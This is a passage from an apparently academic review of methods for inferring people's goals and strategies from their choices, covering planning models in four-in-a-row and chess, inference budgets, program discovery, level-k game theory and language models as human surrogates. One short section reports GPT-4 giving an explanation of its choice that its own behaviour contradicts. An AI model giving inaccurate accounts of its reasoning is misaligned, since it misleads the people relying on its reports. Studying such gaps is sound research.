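In some machine models, "intention" means less than it does in Bratman's work. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) cites Bratman, but in its simulations an intention is just the destination an agent has picked, and it uses "goal" and "intention" interchangeably. To test whether such a model captures commitment, one would have to offer the person something better halfway to their destination and see whether the model predicts that they will turn round.

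### Aims that are still forming

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so the aim a person would endorse on reflection does not always already exist for a survey to find, as the approaches above assume. They suggest modelling this process in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against one another as far as possible, and then decides.

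The middle stage can fail when a person has no way to weigh one value against another. Their example is someone choosing between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may know exactly how each country does on freedom and on security, and still be unable to compare the two overall. This differs from indifference, because a slightly nicer flat in one country would settle the choice for an indifferent person but not for this one. A utility function cannot represent this, because it gives each option a number, so one option must rank higher or the two must tie. The person will eventually go or stay, and a model trained on that choice will record a preference that may not have existed beforehand.

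The interview study is consistent with this, since talking about what they want may help people form a view as well as report it. Alternatively, the interviews may simply have collected more information than the form did. The study's preference ratings cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The philosopher Agnes Callard describes a more radical case, which she calls *aspiration*. A student signs up for a music class because she hopes to come to love classical music. She does not love it yet, and she cannot work out by thinking harder what she would come to love about it. She is acting on a value that she only partly grasps. Her present enjoyment is a poor guide to her aim. The considered judgement of the person she may become is a poor guide too, because that person does not exist yet and might prefer jazz.

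A model could still correctly predict what the student would choose in a hurry, after a night's sleep, or after an argument with a friend, and experimenters could test each prediction by arranging the situation. It could also identify the values she is weighing. Where she has no settled preference, a model that assigned her none would be more accurate than one that assigned a number. A model could also represent that she is trying to learn to like something, which would explain why she keeps going to concerts that bore her.

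A model cannot correctly identify which of a person's conflicting preferences reflects what she really wants unless someone has first decided what "really" means. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan count the patient, far-sighted self's preferences as the person's actual ones, and say openly that they chose this perspective. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable. It is often sensible, but people can be too strict with themselves as well as too lax. The owner of the smart pantry, for example, did not want a life without any Doritos.

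If an assistant assumes that the music student wants what she enjoys now, it will play her pop every evening. She will probably listen to it, and if she never comes to love anything else, the assistant's predictions will stay correct.

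## Strategies as procedures that can be recovered from choices

Chess players nearly always want to win, so someone watching a game can take the goal as given and ask how the players choose their moves. Suppose Anna and Ben reach the same position in separate games and play the same strong knight move. Anna worked it out by imagining the move, the likely replies and her answers to them. Ben had seen the position in a book and remembered what to play. They had the same goal and made the same move, but their strategies differed because they chose the move by different procedures.

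The move alone doesn't show which procedure either of them used, but other evidence can. In a position that no book covers, Ben has nothing to remember, while Anna can calculate as before. With three seconds left on the clock, Anna is the one in trouble. Their eyes should move differently too, because Anna has to look at squares where pieces might land several moves later, and Ben only has to recognise the position. (Most real players do some of both.)

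### Strategies as short programs

Correa, Griffiths and Daw (2024), in *Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning*, make the definition precise by writing a strategy as two rules:

new memory = f(old memory, last action, what happened)

next action = g(new memory, last action, what happened)

The rule f determines what the person carries forward, and g turns that into a choice. Someone playing two slot machines might use *win-stay, lose-shift*, repeating a choice that paid and switching after one that didn't. The player needs no memory before the last trial, so f does nothing. Another player might keep a tally, giving a machine a point whenever it pays or the other one doesn't, and play the machine with more points.

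| Results so far | Win-stay, lose-shift | Tally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left paid | Left | Left |
| Left did not pay | Right | Right |
| Left paid twice | Left | Left |
| Left paid twice, then did not pay | Right | Left |

The strategies lead to different choices only in the last row, when a machine with a good record fails once, so a researcher whose data ended before that failure could not tell them apart.

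Correa and colleagues found these programs by computer search, not by fitting them to people. The search looked for programs that were short and earned a lot, and the researchers varied how much each of those counted. Win-stay, lose-shift was among the simple solutions, but the tally earned much more. Some of the other programs resemble real behaviour, including one that counts wins and ignores losses, as rodents did in an earlier experiment. This kind of search shows which strategies would be worth using, but researchers have to fit candidates to a person's choices to find out which one that person uses.

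### Planning depth in four-in-a-row

Chess is hard to model in this way because its players know so much. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs et al., 2023) used a simpler game, a version of noughts and crosses on a 4-by-9 board where four in a row wins. The game still has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, too many for players to memorise.

Their model scores a position quickly and then looks ahead. To score a position, it counts patterns on the board, such as three pieces in a line with a gap, multiplies each count by a weight and adds the results. To look ahead, it repeatedly extends whichever line of play currently seems best. Suppose black has two candidate moves with scores of 2.3 and 1.8. The model extends the first and finds a reply by white that would leave black with only 0.3. White will presumably play that reply, so the first move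 is now worth 0.3 and the model extends the second instead. The model also drops unpromising lines, adds random error to its scores and sometimes leaves a pattern out of the count, so it can make mistakes like a person's.

The team fitted the model separately to each of 40 people who played against one another. The model predicted 40.8% of the moves left out of the fitting, well above chance. It also predicted how long people took over each move (an average correlation of 0.35) and, in a separate experiment that tracked ten people's eye movements, which empty squares they looked at (0.54). These correlations are modest, but they are the sort of evidence a process model needs, because a model that only forecasts moves makes no prediction about thinking time or gaze.

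Planning depth in this model is the length of the best line of play the model has found when it stops searching. Over five sessions of practice, the planning depth of 30 people rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and they overlooked fewer patterns. Their quick judgement of positions did not improve. In a group of 1,000 phone app users, people also planned more deeply and overlooked fewer patterns as they gained experience. Their quick judgement started out worse than the first group's and improved.

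*Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) discusses these results as a contribution to a long debate among psychologists about whether expertise comes mainly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. The results don't clearly favour either side. Stronger players were also better at reconstructing from memory the patterns that the model uses to judge positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that sharper perception lets experts judge more positions per second, and so search deeper. By contrast, *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* finds that people new to a game look ahead quickly and not very far.

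To check that planning depth measures thinking, van Opheusden and colleagues limited people to 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Depth rose with the time allowed, as expected, but playing strength did not. According to the model, this is because people overlooked more patterns when they had longer. I would put less weight on this part of the result, because it is not obvious why extra time would make people less attentive.

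The absolute depth is also uncertain. The model's estimate of four to six moves is higher than people report, partly because the model stops searching at random, often well after its decision has settled. The estimates are lower with a rule that stops the search when searching further is unlikely to change the decision. Researchers cannot infer from choices how soon people stop, because a player who stops at once and one who keeps checking will make the same move. However, depth still increases with practice across a range of stopping points.

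### What the planning model missed

A model can pass many tests and still leave out something that people do. Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, looked for such gaps in the four-in-a-row model with 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million users of the phone app. They trained neural networks on 90% of the games to predict the next move. On games kept for testing, the largest network picked the user's move 41.7% of the time and the planning model did so 34.9% of the time, with average losses of 1.87 and 2.17 nats respectively. The planning model had one set of parameters for all users, so its score is not comparable with the 40.8% above. Larger networks had stopped doing much better, so the team took the largest network's score as an estimate of the noise ceiling. Oh and Gobet propose using small fine-tuned language models in the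 same way.

This method is scientific regret minimisation, which Binz and colleagues later used with Centaur. It suits four-in-a-row because most positions beyond the opening occur only once in the data. The planning model predicted a different move from the person's in about 2.7 million test positions, and a single move is not enough to tell whether the person slipped. A network can help because it learns from many similar positions at once.

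Kuperwajs and colleagues examined by hand the positions where the network and the planning model disagreed most. They found that the planning model often failed to block an immediate threat and built up its own attack instead, a mistake that people did not make systematically. A blocking move may create no pattern of the player's own, so the model's quick judgement scored it low, and the model dropped it before searching far enough ahead to find that not blocking would lose the game. Giving extra weight to blocking threats lowered the model's prediction loss by 0.031 nats per move. Adjusting for people's habit of opening in the corners helped slightly. A third change, based on the idea that people value lines they can no longer complete, gave no further improvement.

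An improvement of 0.031 nats closes only about a tenth of the 0.30-nat gap between the planning model and the network. The rest consists of regularities that a network can learn from the data but nobody has yet described. Some may have nothing to do with planning, such as a tendency to start in a corner, for which there is no strategic reason.

### Predicting chess moves, with and without search

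Research on modelling human chess players has mostly started from predicting their moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of networks that predict human moves. Each network learned from players in one rating range and predicts a move from the position without looking ahead. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the set with one network for all skill levels. A later system, Allie, processes the sequence of moves much as a language model processes text, and also predicts how long the player will think.

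*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared all of these on 884,049 positions from fast online games. The test leaves out opening moves, which are easy to memorise, and moves made after either player's clock had run low.

| Model | Moves predicted correctly | Uses earlier moves | Searches ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maia, nearest rating range | 51.6% | No | No |
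| Maia-2 | 52.0% | No | No |
| Allie | 55.7% | Yes | No |
| Allie with search | 55.9% | Yes | Yes |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | Yes | No |

Earlier moves seem to help a good deal in predicting a player's next move. *Otter* (2026), a chess model that uses the clock and the moves so far, correctly predicts 55.2% of moves in its own tests, compared with 47.6% for a version given only the position. The position contains nearly everything needed to find the best move, so most of this gain must come from facts about the players, such as a plan they are partway through or a shortage of time.

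Search raises Allie's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. The search explores possible continuations using networks trained on human games, and explores more of them when Allie predicts that a person would think for longer. The gain could be this small even if people do calculate, because a network trained on millions of games can learn which moves people usually reach by calculating, without a separate search step. Such a network may even look ahead internally, since Monroe and colleagues cite earlier work that found signs of learned planning inside a chess network.

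Search improves predictions much more when the players are very strong. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) had Maia-3 propose sixteen moves and scored each with Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human. A small network then learned to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. Adding Stockfish's scores to this design lowered the prediction loss by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900 on the website Lichess, 5.1% for those rated 2900 to 3000, and 9.6% for those above 3000. In the board game Go, a similar addition didn't lower the loss for strong amateurs but lowered it by about 2% for professionals. The gain for professionals was similar in games from 2014–15 and from 2025, so it probably doesn't come from players memorising what engines recommend.

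Carlson takes this as evidence that experts check a few candidate moves by calculating. The gain was largest where Maia-3's top-ranked move failed for tactical reasons and the human avoided it, which fits that account. But Stockfish's score measures how good a move is, and Ben would also avoid bad moves if he had a good enough memory for similar positions. The scores show that elite players choose moves that survive calculation, but they could do so without calculating at the board. Most players rated below 2800 had no Stockfish scores to test, so the results also don't show at what rating search starts to matter.

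### Estimating how much a person computes

Noisy rationality treats every mistake as a slip by someone who knows the true value of each action, so it describes short-sighted planners badly. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives the example of someone in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one. She goes to the orange star when the route to it is easy to find. In another maze, the orange star is just as near but the route is harder to work out, and she goes to the blue one. Noisy rationality cannot explain the change, because the true values are the same in both mazes.

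Their alternative gives each person an *inference budget*, which is the number of steps the planner runs before the person has to act. The observer doesn't know the budget, so the model averages over the possibilities:

P(action) = Σ P(budget) × P(action | goal, budget)

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 70% chance that the person has a small budget and a 30% chance that she has a large one. With a small budget she finds the hard route 10% of the time, and with a large budget 80%. The observer therefore gives her a 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 31% chance of finding it. If she finds it, the probability that her budget is large rises from 30% to 0.24/0.31 = 77%. The calculation takes little compute for planners that improve their answer step by step, because one long run also produces the answers for all the shorter budgets.

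In simulated mazes, this method recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of moves, against 20% for noisy rationality. That was an easy test, because the simulated people planned exactly as the method assumes. Real chess games were harder:

| Chess model | Moves predicted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| No search | 42.1% |
| The same amount of search for everyone | 43.6% |
| Budgets inferred for each rating group | 44.2% |

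Jacob and colleagues used a small network and different games, so these scores don't show how the method compares with Maia. Most of the improvement comes from having any search at all. The better argument for the budgets is that they were larger for stronger players, for people facing stronger opponents and in slower games, although the fitting didn't require any of these patterns.

An inferred budget is measured in the steps of an assumed planner. If Anna examines ten well-chosen moves and someone else needs a hundred to reach the same decision, a model that assumes one way of searching may give them the same budget. Even so, a rough estimate of the budget can prevent a mistake about goals. An assistant that inferred a small budget for the person in the maze could tell her which way to turn for the orange star, instead of concluding that she preferred the blue one, as it would if it ignored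 budgets.

### Readable strategies extracted from data

All the planning models above rely on a researcher to think of the right kind of procedure. Several newer methods start from the choices and look for a procedure that people can read.

*Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) uses very small recurrent networks. A recurrent network carries a few numbers from one trial to the next, so it learns its own versions of f and g. If its memory is a single number, a researcher can plot how that number changes after a win and after a loss. A loss on the left machine would always set the number to the same value if the network had learned win-stay, lose-shift, but would move it one step from its current value if the network had learned the tally. Correa and colleagues object that such networks still take considerable effort to interpret,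 and that a few smoothly varying numbers poorly suit strategies that depend on remembering particular trials.

Another approach produces the strategy as computer code. In Castro and colleagues' (2025) system, a language model repeatedly rewrites short programs, and the search favours those that best predict the choices of people or animals. However, the data for each session include what happened on every trial, so a program might score well by using the reward that followed the choice on trial 10 to "predict" that choice.

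Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, try to prevent this in a system called DisCo. It rejects a program that fails any of four checks:

1. The same input must always give the same prediction.
2. The program must not read the choice that it is predicting.
3. Scrambling the data from later trials must not change the prediction.
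4. The program must not count backwards from the end of the data, because its prediction for the first trial could then depend on the last one.

DisCo ranks the remaining programs by the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = k ln n + 2 × total loss

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters and n the number of choices, and a lower score is better. With 100 choices, an extra parameter is worth including only if it reduces the total loss by at least 2.3 nats. DisCo's programs beat standard hand-written models on all three tasks that Kwon and colleagues tried. Their average score was 221 against 255 on the two-step task, but only 74 against 76 on a learning task in which the best of three options kept changing.

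The learning task shows how a readable program can suggest a new, testable explanation of people's choices. In the hand-written model, people differ in how strongly they react to good and bad outcomes. DisCo's program has a single learning rate, and people differ instead in how quickly they forget about options they haven't chosen lately. This new account makes its own prediction, that people will be slower to return to an option the longer they have left it alone.

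When Kwon and colleagues switched off the checks for the two-step task, up to 17.8% of the programs accepted by the search gave random outputs, and up to 2.5% used the choice they were meant to predict. None used future outcomes, which the checks also test for. In one comparison the average score looked better without the checks (199 against 221), though it varied much more between runs. A researcher relying on the score alone could therefore have preferred an invalid model.

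### Several programs for one mistake

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, used programs to explain individual wrong answers. Their puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The method, Behavior-Conditioned Symbolic Synthesis, starts with a program that solves the puzzle correctly. A language model receives the program along with a person's wrong answer, and proposes changes to at most eight lines. The method then runs each altered program and keeps it only if it produces that wrong answer. (On larger grids, one or two squares may differ.)

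After setting aside near misses and answers that copied a grid from the puzzle, LeGris and colleagues reproduced 49.1% of 7,402 wrong attempts. They also tried every possible change to a single line on half of the puzzles, which reproduced only 25.8% of the wrong attempts there. So a good share of people's mistakes look like they come from consistently applying a slightly wrong rule.

In one puzzle, the solver has to colour every shape blue except the odd one out, which becomes red. The most common wrong answer matches a program that always makes the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. About a fifth of the mistakes that the method reproduced came from programs that fit only some of the examples, and these programs fit the first example more often than the last. People may check a rule against the examples in order and stop too early. But the puzzle designers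 may also have put simpler examples first, which an oversimplified rule would tend to fit anyway.

The method found a median of two distinct programs that could explain each wrong answer, and four or more for at least a quarter of the answers. In one puzzle, each isolated coloured square has to become a 3-by-3 block of a new colour. Two different procedures produce the same wrong grid, in which the blocks are right except that each centre keeps its old colour. The person may have thought that only background squares should change, or may have drawn a ring around each centre and forgotten to recolour the centre itself.

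LeGris and colleagues measured the problem using 148 mistakes they had generated themselves, so they knew which program had produced each one. When they allowed changes to three lines, the method found a matching program for all but one mistake. But it found the original program only about two-thirds of the time, even though the programs ran without noise and in a known programming language, neither of which is true of real people.

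A new grid might help to choose between the two explanations if the two procedures gave different answers on it, but more people giving the same wrong answer on the first grid would not. If the new grid had two coloured squares side by side, someone who thinks only the background changes should leave both alone, while someone who draws rings should paint over the neighbours. Asking the same person about a second grid would also be a fairer test of any one program, because the search picked that program for matching the person's first answer. If two procedures give the same answer on every grid, only evidence about how the person reached the answer can distinguish them.

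### Tracing what people look at

Psychologists call the collection of such evidence *process tracing*. In a method called Mouselab, researchers hide the facts people need for a decision in boxes on a screen, and people open the boxes one at a time. In some versions, they pay to open each box. Researchers get a record of what each person looked at, in what order, and when they decided that more information was not worth the price.

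Suppose Maya is choosing between three cafés. Six boxes hide the price of a coffee and the length of the walk for each café. The corner café is both the cheapest and the nearest, so three different procedures would lead her to choose it.

| Procedure | Boxes she opens | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the cheapest | The three prices | Corner café |
| Weigh price against distance | All six | Corner café |
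| Take the first one that is good enough | Both boxes for the corner café | Corner café |

If Maya opens only the prices, she cannot have weighed them against distance. Experiments can study planning in the same way, by having people pay to reveal the rewards at places on a map before they choose a route. The order of their clicks suggests whether they are working forwards from the start or backwards from the best destination.

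More than one strategy can still fit the record of what a person looked up. If Maya opens all six boxes, she may have weighed everything, or she may have looked at everything and then taken the cheapest. Charging for information can also change the strategy the experimenter wants to observe, since people may look up less than they would if all the facts were visible. Eye tracking avoids the charge, but a glance at a square doesn't prove that the person considered moving there.

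LeGris and colleagues say their method next needs measurements such as eye tracking and response times, and they suggest having people think aloud. Response times are the easiest to collect, because a computer can record them without changing the task. They could also help show how soon people stop searching in four-in-a-row, which researchers could not determine from choices alone. A player who keeps checking after settling on a move will play the same move as one who doesn't, but will take longer.

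## Strategies that depend on what others will do

On some mornings Maya wants a quiet table more than good coffee. The quieter of the two cafés near her is the one that fewer people have chosen, so she has to guess where others will go, while some of them are guessing what people like her will do. If she guesses wrong and ends up in a crowd, an observer who ignored her guess might conclude that she likes company. A model of her strategy therefore has to include her beliefs about what other people will do.

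The four-in-a-row model avoided this problem by assuming that the opponent would make whichever reply looked strongest. That doesn't work as well when people choose at the same time, because there is no move to reply to. The classical solution is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices, one per player, where no player could do better by changing only their own. It assumes that players have correct beliefs about each other and always choose the best response to those beliefs. In experiments, people often have wrong beliefs about each other and also fail to choose the best response to them.

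### Levels of reasoning and noisy responses

*Level-k* models assume that people reason about each other only to a limited depth. A level-0 player ignores the others and, in the simplest version, chooses at random. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and chooses accordingly. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on.

Economists also allow for mistakes, using what they call *quantal response*. It is the same noisy rationality as in inverse planning, applied to games. Suppose one player, called Row, chooses between A and B while the other, Column, chooses between C and D. Then

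P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[EU(A) − EU(B)]))

EU(A) = q × u(A, C) + (1 − q) × u(A, D)

EU is expected utility, u(A, C) is what Row gets if Row chooses A and Column chooses C, and q is the probability Row assigns to Column choosing C. A higher β means less noise. The value of q depends on Row's level of reasoning. A level-1 Row sets it to ½, while a level-2 Row calculates it by applying the same two formulas to a level-1 Column.

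### One game with several explanations

In this game, the first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's. Both players are risk-neutral, so their utility equals their payoff.

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row plays A | 8, 3 | 2, 7 |
| Row plays B | 5, 4 | 6, 5 |

Column does better with D whatever Row does, and Row's best answer to D is B, so the Nash equilibrium is B and D.

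A level-1 Row reasons less deeply and treats C and D as equally likely, so A is worth 5 and B is worth 5.5. With β = 1, Row picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^0.5), or about 38%.

A level-2 Row assumes that Column is a level-1 player, who expects A and B to be equally likely. For that Column, C is worth 3.5 and D is worth 6, so Column picks C with probability 1/(1 + e^2.5) = 0.08. A is then worth about 2.5 to Row and B about 5.9, so Row picks A 3% of the time.

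If 38 out of 100 people pick A, the group may be level-1 players with β = 1. But level-2 players with β = 0.29 also pick A 38% of the time, so we cannot tell shallow reasoning from noise using this game, however many people play it.

A different game can, such as one that swaps Column's payoffs so that C becomes the better choice for Column. A level-1 Row would still make the same choice, because a level-1 player never uses the other player's payoffs.

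| Row player | Picks A in the original game | Picks A with Column's payoffs swapped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1, β = 1 | 38% | 38% |
| Level 2, β = 1 | 3% | 92% |
| Level 2, β = 0.29 | 38% | 55% |
| Level 2, β = 1, but thinks Column chooses at random | 38% | 38% |

The last player thinks about Column but doesn't expect them to choose sensibly, so this player makes the same choices as a level-1 player in every game. We could distinguish the two only with evidence of how Row decides, such as whether Row ever looked at Column's payoffs.

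### A test on 2,416 games

Researchers need many different games to tell such explanations apart, and earlier studies had few. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) generated 2,416 two-by-two games, 17 times as many as the largest earlier meta-analysis covered. They collected 93,460 decisions from 4,673 Americans, who each played 20 games. Players faced a new opponent in every game and didn't learn the results until the end, so the data show how people play a game the first time they see it.

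The team trained a neural network to predict, from the eight payoffs alone, what share of people would choose each row. They then used the network as a yardstick for the theories. A theory's *completeness* is the share of the network's improvement over random guessing that the theory also achieves:

completeness = (error of guessing − error of theory) / (error of guessing − error of network)

For example, guessing had a mean squared error of 0.0875, a level-1 model 0.0218 and the network 0.0073. The level-1 model therefore made 0.0657/0.0802 = 82% of the possible improvement. (The published scores average this with the same calculation for R², which measures how closely the predictions rise and fall with people's choices.)

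| Model | Completeness |
| --- | --- |
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level 1, with noise and risk aversion | 82% |
| Level 2, with noise, risk aversion and a separate belief about others' noise | 86% |
| Level 1, with a network setting the noise for each game | 91% |
| Level 2, with networks setting own noise and believed noise for each game | 96% |
| Mixture of levels, with networks also setting the mixture for each game | 97% |

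Completeness depends on how good the network is. About 39 people played each game, so when they split evenly, chance adds roughly 0.006 to a perfect model's squared error. The network's error of 0.0073 is therefore probably close to the lowest any model could reach.

Even the 22% figure overstates how well the Nash equilibrium predicts people's choices. The 2024 preprint of the same title reports an R² of 24% for the equilibrium, but its squared error was 0.1625, nearly twice that of guessing, because it tends to predict that everybody will make the same choice. The model of a noisy level-1 player does remarkably well by comparison, given that it uses the same few parameter values for every game.

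### What the hybrid models add

The plain network might predict that 38% of people will choose A, but it doesn't explain why. The hybrid models in the last three rows of the table keep the two formulas and use networks only to set the formulas' parameters for each game. Their predictions therefore come with a reason, for example that people find it hard to see the best response in that game.

According to Zhu and colleagues, games differ most in how noisily people respond. A model that fixes everyone at level 2 but lets the noise vary between games reaches 96% completeness, and letting the mixture of levels vary too adds one percentage point. Completeness is 94% when only the player's own noise varies, compared with 74% when only the noise the player expects in the opponent's choices varies. The 74% figure looks odd, because that model includes the 86% model as a special case and should do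 at least as well. The network may have trained badly, so the comparison is weak evidence about which kind of noise matters more.

The 96% is also weak evidence that people reason at level 2. In the worked game, a level-2 model can produce any share for A below half if its noise is adjusted, and in the swapped version it can produce any share at all if the believed noise is adjusted too. The networks had to predict games they had not seen, so they must have learned some regularity in people's behaviour, but the formulas did little to restrict what that regularity could be.

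The better evidence comes from asking which features of a game go with noisy play. Zhu and colleagues used a regression that drops unhelpful features, and combined the seven that remained into a *complexity index*. These had the largest weights:

- People respond less noisily if some equilibrium gives both players their highest possible payoff. The worked game has no such outcome, since Row would like 8 and Column 7, and the equilibrium gives them 6 and 5.
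- They respond more noisily if their own highest payoff is large, if it exceeds the other player's, or if their payoffs vary a lot.
- They respond more noisily if it takes more steps of reasoning to reach the equilibrium. Row needs two in the worked game, first seeing that Column will play D and then choosing B.
- They respond more noisily if each option is better in a different case. A beats B by 3 against C and loses by 4 against D, so Row has to weigh one against the other.

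Some of this may reflect scale rather than difficulty. A difference of 3 points probably matters less to people when payoffs run up to 50, and a model with a fixed β would treat this lower sensitivity as noise. The preprint also predicted that higher payoffs would make games easier, but the weight indicated the opposite.

The index explains only a third of the variation in the noise that the network assigned, so it captures only part of what the network learned. But it passed a preregistered test on 500 new games with 1,008 new people, who also rated how sure they were that they had chosen well. In games with a higher index, people took longer (a correlation of 0.23), felt less sure (0.24), and responded less to differences in expected utility. These correlations are small, but the hybrid models' noise was fitted only to choices. If it did nothing more than improve that fit, there would be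 no reason to expect it to be higher in games where people answered more slowly and less confidently.

### Language models in place of human players

Researchers would like to use a language model in place of the 4,673 people. Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) tried this with the 11–20 game in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*. Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The obvious request is 20. Someone who expects that should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on, so the request roughly shows how many steps of reasoning the player took.

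In the original experiment, with 108 people, the typical request was 17, which is level 3. Gao and colleagues ran eight language models 1,000 times each in early 2024. Requests were mostly 19 or 20 for every model except GPT-3.5, whose requests were more spread out than people's. Changing the language of the instructions, or telling the model to play like a human, shifted the requests but did not make them match people's.

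A request of 20 need not come from shallow reasoning. Claude 3 Opus explained its high requests as fairness to the other player, which would be a different goal rather than a lower level of reasoning. But such explanations are unreliable. GPT-4 attributed its choice of 19 to a dislike of losses, yet it also chose 19 in a version of the game where the size of the possible loss was fixed.

Centaur, which was trained on human data, gave varied answers, but their distribution still differed from people's. Only a version of GPT-4o that Gao and colleagues had fine-tuned on the original participants' choices and reasons gave a distribution they could not distinguish from the human one. They recognise that this fine-tuning is close to giving the model the answers.

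The same models had done well in earlier studies of a more famous game, the *beauty contest*, in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If others choose at random, the average is 50 and the best answer is 33. If others all choose 33, the best answer is 22, and repeating this reasoning leads to the equilibrium of 0. The models correctly recited the rules of the beauty contest 75–100% of the time but almost never those of the 11–20 game, so some of their apparent skill may have come from having read about the contest. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, proposes a general version of this explanation, in which people depart from the equilibrium because they can do only a limited amount of computation, whereas a language model can retrieve the solution to a well-known game without computing it.

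Remembering that the solution to a beauty contest is 0 doesn't help a player win, because playing 0 against ordinary people usually loses. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 newer models against records of real players. The table shows three results for some of them. The first is how far the model's opening numbers were from people's, measured by the average distance they would have to move to match the human distribution. The second is the model's average error in predicting a particular person's next number from earlier rounds. The third is how well the model did when it tried to win.

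| Model | Distance from people's opening numbers | Error on a person's next number | Sessions won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.5 | 11.2 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.7 | 11.0 | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.1 | 10.6 | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.5 | 11.0 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19.1 | 11.2 | 16% |
| Centaur | 15.7 | 15.5 | 4% |

GPT-4.1 won more often than the two GPT models above it, although it is older and was not trained to reason step by step. The newer models may reason too far and choose opening numbers near 0, far from the numbers people choose. After seeing a few rounds, they predicted individuals about as well as GPT-4.1 did. Centaur came closest to the spread of people's opening numbers but was worst at the other two tasks, so a model can resemble a population without being much use for predicting one member of it or for beating a group.

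The win rates are hard to judge without knowing how often a typical player wins. In a group of ten, a typical player would win about 10% of the time, so 17% would be rather good. Results like these also depend on the details of the test. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium (2025)* notes that language models' strategic play varies considerably with the model family and prompt style.

### Repeated play

Most of this evidence comes from games that people play once, without feedback or conversation, but in everyday life people usually get to know each other. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors in which 411 people had each played against one of 15 simple programs. The equilibrium strategy is to choose at random, but every program had a pattern that an attentive player could exploit. Four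 language models then played against the same programs under matching rules.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did against programs that followed a fixed pattern. This was mostly because they found the pattern sooner; people who kept playing ended up with a similar win rate. A smaller model, GPT-OSS-120B, got worse as the game went on.

Wang and colleagues used automated program discovery to fit short, readable programs to each player's choices and find out what the players were doing differently. The best simple program for people counts how often the opponent has played each move. The Gemini programs keep a separate count for each previous move, and the GPT-5.1 program tracks even more of the history. If an opponent cycles through rock, paper and scissors, it plays each a third of the time, so the overall count reveals no pattern, but the separate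 counts show that paper always follows rock.

This suggests that the language models have a richer model of the opponent than people do. But the program for people has a second part, a table of how well each move has scored after each combination of previous moves. The program can use this table to exploit the cycle without predicting the opponent, because the table records that scissors scores well after the opponent's rock. Whether people have a simple model of their opponent therefore depends on which part of the program counts as the model. Wang and colleagues offer the programs as hypotheses and do not claim that they describe how anyone decides. The programs also describe an average person, so an expert might need a different one.

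None of the programs represents an opponent who is also modelling the player, so in that sense they are all level 1. This is consistent with the finding that both people and language models did worse against opponents that adapted to them.

### Negotiation in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy adds conversation. Seven players negotiate in private, write down their moves and reveal them together, and nobody has to keep a promise. A program that learns only by playing copies of itself can become strong in chess, but in Diplomacy it may settle on conventions that human allies don't share. In the early 2020s, researchers dealt with this through *human-regularised search*, which chooses moves by

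π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(u(a)/λ)

Here τ(a) is the probability that a network trained on human games gives to move a, and u(a) is how good the move looks after search. A large λ keeps the program close to human play, and as λ shrinks, the program increasingly favours the moves with the highest u(a). If τ gave every move the same probability, the formula would reduce to the noisy response, with β = 1/λ.

Meta's Cicero (2022) combined this kind of planning with a language model that wrote messages to fit Cicero's planned moves and the moves it sought from its partner. Over 40 anonymous online games, it scored more than twice the human average. To do this, it had to predict people's moves fairly well. But the score measures how well it played with them, and a program can negotiate successfully while being wrong about why its partners agreed.

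## Modelling one particular person

Cicero's opponents were anonymous strangers, so a good general model of how people negotiate helped it a great deal. An assistant that works for Maya every day also needs a model of how she differs from other people.

A *population model* predicts the distribution of choices or answers across a whole group, such as the share of commuters who will buy a coffee. A *type model* gives different predictions for different kinds of people, usually sorted by facts such as age, sex and income. An *individual model* predicts what Maya will do, including where she differs from others of her type. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model of populations and types. It used no interviews or individual records, and it correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84% of the time. That would be useful to a pollster,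 but such a model makes the same predictions for Maya as for a neighbour who belongs to all the same groups.

### An exact average that tells nobody apart

Suppose four people rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they are to apply for a certain job, and three models predict their ratings.

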